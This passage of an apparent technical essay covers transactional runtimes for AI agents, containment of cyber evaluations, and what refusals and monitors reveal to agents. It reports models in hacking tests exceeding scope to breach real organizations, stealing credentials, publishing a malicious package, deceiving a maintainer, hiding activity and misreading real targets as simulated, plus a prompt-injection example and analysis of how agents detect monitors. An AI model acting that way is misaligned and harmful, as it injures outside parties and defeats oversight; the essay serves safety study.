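- *Isolation*: agents working in parallel must not corrupt one another's work, whether through files, prompts or memory.
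- *Durability*: the effects and the evidence for them remain on record after the model's context is gone.

Consistency changes the most. A database can test whether a balance is negative, but it has no test for whether a conclusion follows from the data. The researchers' data-analysis agent estimates this with a small language model. The model's confidence in a piece of code *y* of *n* tokens, given a context *c*, is

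conf(*y* | *c*) = exp((1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)).

The agent computes its confidence with and without the evidence it has gathered. If the evidence hardly changes the confidence, the code probably isn't based on that evidence, and the agent tries again. This comparison is a useful warning sign, but it depends on a model's estimate, unlike a database's guarantee.

On 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6 percent, against 64.0 for Claude Code with the same model, Qwen3.5. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the agent led by less, 77.4 to 74.2, at about five times the cost. Isolation clearly helped, since the agent's score in one subject area fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when Sun and colleagues let failed attempts remain in its files and memory. But data-analysis tasks don't test the atomicity of a payment or a message.

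### A refund and an email

Suppose a customer reports that an 80-dollar kettle arrived broken. The agent has to read the customer's record, draft an apology and issue a refund, and the shop wants a check before any money leaves. A runtime like Atomix could handle the task this way:

| Step | What the runtime does | If the task fails here | Seen outside so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Runs the query and notes the version | Nothing to undo | An entry in the database's log |
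| Draft the email | Stages it in private storage | Discards it | Nothing more |
| Issue the refund | Stages the call and reports it as queued | Drops the call | Nothing more |
| Check | Rereads the order and consults a fraud service | Drops the refund and the email | The fraud service knows about the planned refund |
| Commit | Sends the refund, then the email | Needs compensation for whatever has left | The bank and the customer see the result |

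The developer could instead label the refund reversible. Atomix would then pay immediately and charge the customer again if the check failed. That would give the agent a real response from the payment service, but the customer might see 80 dollars arrive and disappear. Staging the refund avoids this. *MemTX* (2026), which manages agents' memory in transactions, similarly blocks the refund in its example until the agent has committed the belief that the customer is eligible.

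However, staging delays results that the agent may want to use in later actions. A queued refund has no reference number yet, so the agent can't quote one in the email. The runtime could insert the number when it commits the actions, or the agent could leave it out of the email.

The order of release also matters, and Atomix releases staged effects in the order it recorded them. If the agent queued the email first, the customer might read that the money is on its way just before the payment service rejects the refund. If the agent queued the refund first, the worst case is a refund without an email, which the shop can easily fix. Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which did not.

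### When the order changes during the wait

If a manager takes 20 minutes to approve the kettle refund, a colleague may refund the same customer by phone in the meantime. Staging holds the agent's refund back until it is approved, but this lengthens the check-to-use gap. Atomix's test for outdated reads may not catch the colleague's refund, because Atomix raises a resource's version number only when one of its own transactions commits, and the number stays the same if the colleague works directly in the shop's database.

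The final check therefore has to read the live order again. That read can have side effects, as the seat checker's did, and the order may change once more before the shop sends the refund. According to *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a successful check has to remain protected until the agent uses its result. The shop could lock the order for 20 minutes, but that would bring back the long waits that sagas were meant to avoid. It could also attach a condition to the change itself.

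In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured which condition works best. They tested 16 kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and had a second program alter the data just before the change took effect. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, 45.5 percent of attempts made an unsafe change. Putting the condition into the write itself prevented all the unsafe changes.

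A write that required an unchanged version number failed in 80 percent of the harmless cases, for instance because someone had added an audit note. A write that checked only the relevant facts, such as whether the file was still eligible for deletion, failed in none of them. But the second kind of check protects only against hazards that its rules cover, and it missed all five that they left out. For the kettle refund, "refund this order if it has no refund yet" would work better than "refund this order if its record is unchanged".

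The runtime should also keep the version numbers itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

These conditions work inside one database, so they can't cover the fraud service's answer. Cordon limits the damage by tying each approval to one action, one recipient and a period of time, so an old approval can't authorize a new refund. Shortening that period leaves less time for the facts to change but requires more repeated requests.

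### What the outside services have to provide

Some consequences are beyond any runtime's control. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the company later withdraws. The supplier's action remains, like the train ticket in the seat example. None of the six agent systems they compared, including Atomix and Cordon, controls such reactions. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that outsiders can see reversible effects before the commit, and describe this as a tradeoff for working with unmodified services. A runtime also can't always stage everything, because an agent that negotiates a price has to send an offer to find out how the other side responds.

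Compensation can also fail, since it is a separate operation that needs its own permissions (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). In an Atomix experiment that made compensations fail 30 percent of the time, 43 of 600 transactions left effects behind. Atomix correctly reported all 43, so a person could fix them.

A lost reply causes more trouble. Suppose Atomix releases the kettle refund and the connection breaks before the payment service answers. The runtime doesn't know whether the customer has been paid, and every way of carrying on has a risk:

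- If it sends the refund again, the customer may get 160 dollars.
- If it assumes success, the customer may get an email but no money.
- If it reverses the refund, it may charge a customer who never received one.
- If it gives up, a refund may remain from a task that the records show as cancelled.

Trofimov and Novikov argue that no runtime can settle this alone. The payment service has to accept an idempotency key, offer a way to look up the refund, or provide a lasting acknowledgment. Two irreversible effects at different companies raise a similar problem, since a crash can always come between them. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a runtime can't guarantee that either both effects happen or neither does unless the companies support something like PostgreSQL's prepared transactions.

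The Model Context Protocol has begun to address lost replies. Its November 2025 revision added an experimental feature called tasks, in which a server answers a long request with a handle that the caller can use to retrieve the outcome later. The caller can also ask the server to cancel a task, but this doesn't undo what the server has already done. If the connection breaks before the handle arrives, the runtime still can't determine whether the refund went out.

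## Safety tests that reached real organizations

Runtimes like Atomix hold back an agent's riskiest calls until the checks pass, but a safety evaluation should hold back everything the agent does. Testers give a model a task in an imitation of the real world and record what it does, to learn what it is capable of before anyone relies on it. An evaluation is a large dry run, and it is harmless only if nothing the model does can affect anything outside the imitation.

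That separation matters a lot in tests of hacking ability. Testers often switch off the *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous activity in the released product, to measure the model without its filters. In 2026, several of these tests had a working internet connection, and models used it against organizations that had no part in the test.

### Six runs out of 141,006

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases, reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to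 three organizations in total. Anthropic made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins, although the earliest incident dated from April.

All six runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from another machine on a fictional network. The environments came from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

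A model that can't reach its fictional target will look elsewhere. If it has been told it has no internet access, anything it finds would seem to be part of the exercise. Anthropic points out that realistic details don't prove a target is real, because test networks often include them.

| Model | Runs | Effects outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took one company's credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
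| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful package that ran on 15 machines, then entered a security company's database | Considered that the target might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but developers run so many evaluations that even rare failures will occur. If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of at least one in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 100,000, a developer who carries out 141,006 runs has a 76 percent chance of at least one failure. Real runs aren't independent, because one misconfiguration affects many of them. Failures therefore tend to cluster, and four of the six runs hit the same company.

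Six was also an undercount. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its earlier search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

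### How the models treated signs of a real target

Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When the model couldn't reach the fictional company, it attacked the real one. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this.

The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped only when it found that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

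In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped. It also judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than model failures. By September, it was less reassured. When researchers restarted the research model from points in its own transcript, the model continued the attack in most attempts, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It now identified two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm to finish a task and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue.

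The best evidence for biased interpretation comes from experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result from its run, in isolation, to separate instances of the model and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged that 79 percent of the results pointed to a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly concluded this for only 1 percent of its actions.

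The researchers also restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the network was real. These signs raised the share of attempts in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but with or without them, it went on acting outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of attempts. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reduced publication of the package by the original route to zero, and the model still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of those attempts. The false statement in the prompt therefore explains only part of what happened.

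### A malware scanner that ran the package

In the Mythos 5 run, one check set off another. The evaluation was a check on the model, and the harm to the security company came about because that company was running a check of its own:

1. The model found a document in the fictional company's files that told employees to install a Python package that didn't exist.
2. It decided to create a harmful package with that name and publish it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. It described the registry as simulated, but it was the real PyPI.
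3. After more than a thousand further actions, spent mostly on obtaining an account, it published the package.
4. Fifteen real machines installed the package and ran its code. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to find out whether they are malicious.
5. On one of these machines, the code found the scanner's own access credentials and sent them to the model.
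6. The model used the credentials to enter the security company's live database.

This company was exposed only because it inspected new software more closely than most organizations do. The model published the package without targeting the company and without any information that it existed.

Unlike Claude Code's version query, a malware scanner runs code on purpose, which is safe only if the code can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic's two accounts of what went wrong differ. In July, it believed the scanner had treated PyPI packages as safe to install, but in September it said the scanners installed packages in sandboxes to look for threats. Either way, the package's code could read working credentials and send them out.

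The company could keep its credentials out of the scanning machine and block outgoing connections. But some malware does nothing harmful until it has downloaded further instructions, so a scanner without network access may wrongly pass it. Fake services and worthless credentials would give such a program something to attack, though a well-written one may recognize them as fake. The people who built the model's test network had the same problem.

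PyPI's automatic security systems also limited the damage by removing the package after about an hour. If Anthropic is right about the 15 machines, no ordinary user installed it.

When the scanners began to install the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. The mistake was easy to make because the scanners were programs following a script. Their activity was a real consequence of the model's action, but the model treated it as further evidence that the world was simulated.

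### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, although no network was misconfigured. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that internet access was standard in its hacking tests because agents needed it to download tools and a human attacker would have it too. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers.

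The test consisted of 122 runs of seven models on two imitation corporate networks. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organizations, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are much higher than in Anthropic's review, but they come from a single challenge, and one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

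That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to people directly. One member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, as the security company's scanner should have done, and it caused no harm.

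AISI found no lasting harm from any of the 19 actions, but it acknowledged that several attempts had narrowly failed, and that alert people had stopped them rather than any technical barrier. Some of the people involved still spent time dealing with an attack that came from a safety test. The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected only AISI, because the internet connection exposed everyone else to the agents' actions.

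AISI identified several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had not told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because it had not thought such an instruction necessary. The test also had no live monitoring. General security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28 because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

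One agent also left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. This made the test results less reliable, because testers who count successes over many runs normally assume that each run starts fresh.

### Search queries that became web pages

Agents can leave traces for one another without attacking anything or intending to communicate. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* described a side effect of running BrowseComp, a test in which agents answer questions by finding obscure facts on the web. Some online shops automatically create a permanent page for every search query, including those from agents, even if no product matches. They apparently do this to attract visitors who later type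 similar words into a search engine.

One query was about a teenager's first blog post, from October 2006, describing an anxiety attack while watching *The Ring*. The shop sold nothing that matched, but it created a page whose web address contained most of the query. The page loads normally, so another program can't tell from the server's response that it has no real content. Later agents working on the same question could find the page and read how an earlier agent had approached the question. One agent correctly inferred that other agents had already searched for the same puzzle.

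Each agent had only searched, and its request was probably safe as HTTP defines the term. But each run of the test can slightly change the web that the next run searches, and Anthropic can't undo the change because the pages belong to the shops.

The pages contain guesses about a question rather than its answer, so they matter less than leaked answers. Leaks affected the scores only slightly. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that a better search for unintended solutions lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In a version with several agents, the search flagged 11 answers. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly.

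Blocking known addresses only partly solves the problem of query pages, because each new query may create another page. Testers could instead run the agents against a stored copy of the web. That would keep new traces from building up, but the copy would go out of date and might lack the page that holds the answer.

### A second wall around the test

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes several designs for containing a test. In one, called *nested containment*, the model and its tools run in a sandbox inside an outer boundary that a separate system enforces. Testers can relax the controls in the sandbox to see what the model does, while the outer boundary still protects the real world. The space between the sandbox and the outer boundary can hold monitors, records and an imitation of an outside system. If the model leaves the sandbox, it reaches the imitation, and the testers can watch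 what it does there. They end the run if the model threatens the outer boundary or reaches an agreed limit, or if they can no longer observe it.

Irregular's environment had no such second safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the environment.

Lu's *independent verifier* checks whether a control works. For example, if testers have configured the network to block the public internet, the verifier examines a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether the control blocked a test connection. Neither the agents nor the control can alter this record, and the verifier repeats the check whenever a relevant part of the environment changes. This check would very likely have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment before any model found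 it. If the control is broken, the test connection itself reaches the internet, so testers should direct it at a server they own.

The verifier doesn't have to understand what the model is planning, which makes it harder to mislead than a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. New monitors of that kind, which Anthropic tested on the incident transcripts, missed the Mythos 5 run because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A record of network traffic would have shown a connection to the real PyPI regardless of what the model wrote. Lu also recommends having several supervisors assess risky actions separately and keeping monitors' findings from the agent.

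*Coordinated shutdown* deals with work that continues after an agent stops. The agent may have scheduled a task, started another program or delegated work to another agent. It may also have set up a program that acts when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The environment therefore records everything the agent starts, and the shutdown controller uses this record to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Before stopping the agent, the controller has to disable any program that monitors the signal, because losing the signal would trigger it.

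Lu acknowledges that a shutdown may not undo effects on other organizations' systems. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but what the agent had left on GitHub stayed there until AISI and GitHub removed it together. The removal compensated for the agent's actions without rolling them back, and the maintainer had already read the messages.

Governments have also begun to issue advice. Lu cites joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate on securing AI testing environments.

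### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and resumed them with new controls. By the end of August 2026, it had deployed a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a parallel guardrail, it can't finish after the action has already run. However, ending the task prevents testers from seeing what the model would have done next, which Lu's two boundaries would let them observe.

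Anthropic also asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model itself, and testers confirm this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
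- Testers confirm that the challenge has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task tend to look for ways around it.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor that has been given these limits watches the run and ends it if the model exceeds them.

The escape attempt is a check that could cause the accident it is meant to prevent, so Anthropic wants testers to carry it out without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

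The prompt should also state the model's limits as instructions. If it says "You do not have internet access" and that is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network.

Anthropic tested how reliable such an instruction is. Near points in the Mythos 5 transcript where the model took harmful actions, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of attempts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start would be very far back in the transcript.

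AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

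Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the organizations responsible for them. Irregular told Axios that it was conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks, so it would have ended by early November unless the two sides extended it. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. AISI also planned to have METR review AISI's incident.

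### How realistic a test has to be

Internet access makes a hacking test more realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look things up. Testers can provide much of this without an open connection by storing tools inside the sandbox or allowing connections only to a few approved sites. Approved sites still carry some risk if they accept public contributions. GitHub, for example, is a good place to find tools, but it is also where AISI's agent approached the maintainer.

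A test can also avoid real systems altogether. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a language model made up the result of every action, so the tested model's actions could not affect anyone. GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its task more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. This method can show what a model would try, but it is much less suited to measuring whether an attack would work, because that depends on how real software behaves.

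The usual objection to such simulations is that a model may behave badly only because it has recognized that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic faced this problem when it simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in roughly 30 percent, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

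Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. In replicas of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation while it was publishing a harmful package on the real PyPI.

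Testers who follow this advice have less need for an open connection when they study what a model is willing to do. To learn what it is able to do, they still need real software, but they can run it on their own machines, behind Lu's outer boundary. Those machines are expensive to build and maintain, and Lu suggests that organizations share test environments, along with the evidence that their controls work. Sharing would reduce the cost for each organization, but a fault in a shared environment can affect everyone who uses it. All four incidents that Anthropic found took place in environments built by the same partner.

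## What approval requests and refusals tell the agent

A check can change what the agent knows even if it changes no outside system. When a manager rejects a payment, the agent learns that somebody reviews payments, and perhaps what was wrong with this one. An exact version of this problem arises in database privacy, where researchers tried to protect secret numbers by refusing certain queries.

### A refusal that reveals a number

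Suppose a clinic's database holds a secret test score for each of three patients, and all three scores are different. A program called an auditor lets researchers ask about groups of patients, but it must not let anyone work out a single patient's score. A researcher asks two questions:

1. What is the highest of the three scores? The auditor answers 9. This is safe, because any of the three patients could have the 9.
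2. What is the higher of the first two scores? If the answer were 9, the researcher would know that one of these two patients has it, but not which one. If the answer were lower, the third patient would have to have the 9. The auditor looks up the scores, finds that the answer is 7, and refuses.

The researcher knows that the auditor refuses only if the answer is below 9. The refusal therefore shows that the third patient's score is 9, which it was supposed to hide.

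If scores can be equal, one refusal can reveal all of them. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* show this with an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. The auditor first reports that the three scores add up to 15, then refuses to give the highest. If the highest were above 5, the answer would not show whose score it was. The answer would reveal someone's score only if all three were exactly 5, so the refusal tells the researcher all three.

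A refusal may also reveal more when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, scores run from 0 to 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would narrow a score to a range of about one point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two scores, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. Then it reports that the second and third scores add up to 50. The second score can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The reported sum would have been harmless without the earlier refusal, but the auditor kept track only of its answers.

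### Refusing only on what the asker already knows

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim propose that the auditor decide without looking at the scores (*Denials leak information*, 2013, the journal version of their 2005 paper *Simulatable Auditing*). An auditor is *simulatable* if anyone who knows the new query and the past queries and answers could reproduce its decision. The researcher could therefore have predicted the refusal and learns nothing from it.

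In the first example, a simulatable auditor considers every set of scores that fits the answer 9. In some of them the third patient has the 9, and answering the second question would reveal this. So the auditor refuses the second question whatever the real scores are.

This protection also blocks harmless answers. If the patients are listed in random order, the 9 belongs to one of the first two in two cases out of three, and answering would then be harmless. The original auditor refuses only in the remaining case, but each refusal reveals a score. The simulatable auditor refuses in all three cases, so two-thirds of its refusals are unnecessary. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another way to avoid the leak, for mixtures of sums, maxima and other queries.

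The same distinction applies to an agent's tool calls. If a shop's agent has the rule "no refund above 100 dollars" in its instructions, it can predict that a guardrail will reject a refund of 120 dollars, so it learns nothing from the rejection. But if the guardrail rejects a refund because of a hidden fraud score, the agent learns that this customer's score is high. To make that decision simulatable, the guardrail would have to reject refunds to every customer whose score might be high as far as the agent knows, which means all customers if the agent knows nothing about the scores.

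### When a check is silent

Computer security has a more general standard, called *noninterference*. According to SRI, the research institute whose scientists developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees. Goguen and Meseguer put this into mathematical form in 1982. In the notation of Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a group of users *G* does not interfere with another group *G*′ if, for every sequence of commands *w*,

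View_*G*′(*w*) = View_*G*′(*P*_*G*(*w*)).

Here *P*_*G*(*w*) is the same sequence with all of *G*'s commands removed, and View_*G*′ is everything that *G*′ observes.

For oversight, let *G* be the checkers and approvers and *G*′ the agent. A check is *silent* if the agent observes the same things whether or not the check ran. Transparency, the condition that Ligatti and colleagues set for monitors, instead concerns what outsiders receive. A program that secretly deletes a sentence from an agent's emails may be silent without being transparent.

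An agent that can tell the time can detect an approval pause. If a payment that normally takes one second takes twenty minutes, the timestamp on the result shows the delay. Otherwise, an approval can leave very little trace. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the application resumes the same run after a decision instead of starting a new user turn, so the model may receive only the tool's normal result.

A rejection message gives the agent a different result from the one it would have received without the check. Selective approval requests also give the agent information if it can see which of its actions lead to a request. Suppose a company requires approval only for payments above 500 dollars. The agent can then learn whether a payment was above the limit from whether it led to a request.

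The company could try to make its questions less revealing by also asking about one in a thousand of the smaller payments and letting one in a thousand of the larger ones through without a question. Neither a question nor its absence would then prove which side of the limit a payment was on. This would meet a weaker standard, *nondeducibility*, which requires that no observation rule out any possibility. But if half of all payments are above the limit, a payment that prompts a question still has a 99.9 percent chance of being above it. Purdue University's slides reject nondeducibility as too weak because of a similar example. Asking about every payment would reveal nothing about the limit, but the company's managers would have to answer about twice as many questions.

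To establish that a check is silent, a tester has to run the agent with and without the check and compare what the agent observes. One run isn't enough, because noninterference is defined by comparing runs. The tester also has to decide what counts as an observation, since an approval pause will seem silent if clock readings are left out.

Full noninterference is often too strict to use. A login page has to reveal whether a password was correct, so practical systems need named exceptions. A blocked tool call needs one too, because an agent can't plan its next step sensibly if it treats the call as successful. Designers then have to choose how much to tell the agent beyond the fact that the call was blocked.

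### What the agent receives after a refusal

When a policy blocks a tool call in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, the agent receives an error with the words "Tool execution denied by policy." According to *From Denial to Detour* (2026), the policy's writer can add text to this message, and OpenAI's Codex CLI has a similar feature. How much a refusal discloses therefore depends partly on the people who configure the agent, who may be trying to be helpful without considering what they disclose.

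Even a refusal can disclose facts about the protected data. If an agent tries to read a file and receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found", it learns that the file exists. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that software for tracking private data usually misses this because it follows the data that tools return, and a refused call returns none. If the agent later told an outsider that the file exists, the software would find nothing from the file in the message.

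Chinaei's remedy is to record each refusal as a separate event and treat the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In three constructed scenarios, a prototype blocked every leak, while a simpler version that tracked only returned data missed all three. Chinaei did not measure how often the prototype would block harmless calls. It could do so often, because an honest agent normally responds to a refusal by correcting its mistake, and the prototype marks the corrected call as suspect.

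Refusals can also reveal that a monitor exists. Chinaei cites a 2026 experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents concluded from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

### Lu's silent monitor

For test environments, Lu proposes a pattern called *silent monitoring*. The monitor records the agent's actions, tool calls and network traffic through a one-way channel. It sends its findings to the testers or to controls authorized to act on them. No agent in the environment, including those that help run the test, can read the findings or alter the records.

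Lu argues that a capable agent may change its behaviour or conceal what it can do if it recognizes a monitor, and that an agent that receives the monitor's findings may learn what the testers are looking for. So when the monitor flags something unusual, the testers can let the run continue and watch, as long as the outer boundary holds.

This monitor is silent under the noninterference test for as long as the run lasts. Ending the run is visible, but the stopped agent has no further steps in which to use that information. Other agents could still learn about the intervention if traces survive between runs, as they did when AISI's agents left messages on GitHub.

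The pattern depends on containment. Testers can let an agent attack an imitation bank while they watch, but a real bank can't allow a theft just to avoid alerting the thief. In Lu's comparison, controls in live systems block unsafe actions before they cause harm. A silent monitor can still record events in a live system and alert a person, but once anyone blocks an action, the agent can notice.

### The case for giving a reason

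Most agents that are refused have probably made a mistake or followed instructions from someone other than their user. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user, Alice, wants to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob. While reading Alice's transactions, the agent finds a note planted by an attacker, Eve, and tries to send the money to her instead.

In MetaPermit, a language model describes each proposed call by answering five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's details. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call. Here the recipient doesn't match Alice's request, so the rules block the transfer and the agent receives a warning that explains the mismatch. The agent tries again with Bob's account, and the refund goes through.

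To test whether the explanation mattered, Ma and colleagues ran 70 attack cases in which the rules had blocked a call, each with three kinds of feedback.

| What the agent received | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Second refusal in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for the refusal | 60% | 0% | 56% |
| "Tool call denied" | 53% | 0% | 70% |
| No message | 50% | 3% | 77% |

The last column covers only runs with at least one refusal. Agents that received a reason had fewer further refusals and finished more tasks, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 60 and 50 percent is seven tasks, the 3 percent is two attacks, and all the runs used one model. Still, the agents without a message did no better on security, the supposed benefit of saying less.

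Hiding a blocked action from the agent also causes practical problems, because the agent needs some kind of result. If it receives nothing, it may send the call again. If it receives a false report that a refund went out, an honest agent will tell the customer to expect the money, and any agent that looks up the order will see that the report was false.

Staging partly avoids this problem. When an agent sends an email through Atomix, it receives a truthful reply that the message is queued, whether or not the message will pass the final checks. The agent learns of a refusal only at the end of the transaction, if the runtime reports it, so it has fewer chances to adjust its later calls. An honest agent also loses those chances, and may spend an hour on work that depends on a message the runtime then discards.

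### Cooperative and adversarial agents

A *cooperative* agent is trying to do what its user and overseers want, but may be wrong about the facts or the rules. Giving it the reason for a refusal helps it correct the error. An *adversarial* agent is pursuing something its overseers would refuse, and the same reason helps it learn what they check.

The agent in Ma and colleagues' example fits neither description neatly. It means to help Alice, but for one step it serves Eve. Chinaei also assumes that the harm comes from planted text, not the agent's own aims. An operator who sees only a forbidden call usually can't tell which kind of agent made it.

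Simulatable auditing suggests a compromise in which overseers state the written rules in advance, including spending limits and permitted recipients, and cite the relevant rule when they refuse a request. An adversarial agent learns almost nothing from such a refusal, since it already had the rule. But disclosing the signs a monitor uses to recognize suspicious behaviour could make the monitor less effective, so the monitor's findings can go to a person, who decides what to pass on.

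The compromise works only for rules a company can write down and doesn't mind disclosing. When a monitor stops a call on a vague suspicion, a cooperative agent gets a vague message and may abandon a legitimate task. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this would sometimes happen, though their generic message came from a system with clear rules.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may still recognize a test when the monitor's findings are hidden from it, because the test itself may contain fictional companies, unfinished web pages or a puzzle that no employer would set. If the model behaves differently because it notices these signs, the test no longer measures how it would behave at work.

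Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that a model's belief about whether its environment is real affects its actions, but less than its written reasoning implies. Stronger signs that the network was real changed what the model wrote much more than what it did, although an explicit statement that the host was live stopped it from publishing its package by the original route. The two newer models that did severe harm only after recognizing a simulation are weaker evidence that such beliefs affect actions, because a model may adopt whatever belief lets it finish the task.

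Suppose a model believes that it is in a test in a share *b* of its runs. It does something harmful at the rate *h*ₜ when it believes this and *h*ᵣ when it doesn't. The overall rate of harm is then

*b* *h*ₜ + (1 − *b*) *h*ᵣ.

Suppose *b* is 0.9 in the laboratory and 0.1 in ordinary use. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, with *h*ₜ at 1 percent and *h*ᵣ at 10 percent, the rate is 1.9 percent in the laboratory and 9.1 percent in use. If it behaves worse when it suspects a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt, with *h*ₜ at 30 percent and *h*ᵣ at 1 percent, the rate is 27.1 percent in the laboratory and 3.9 percent in use. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

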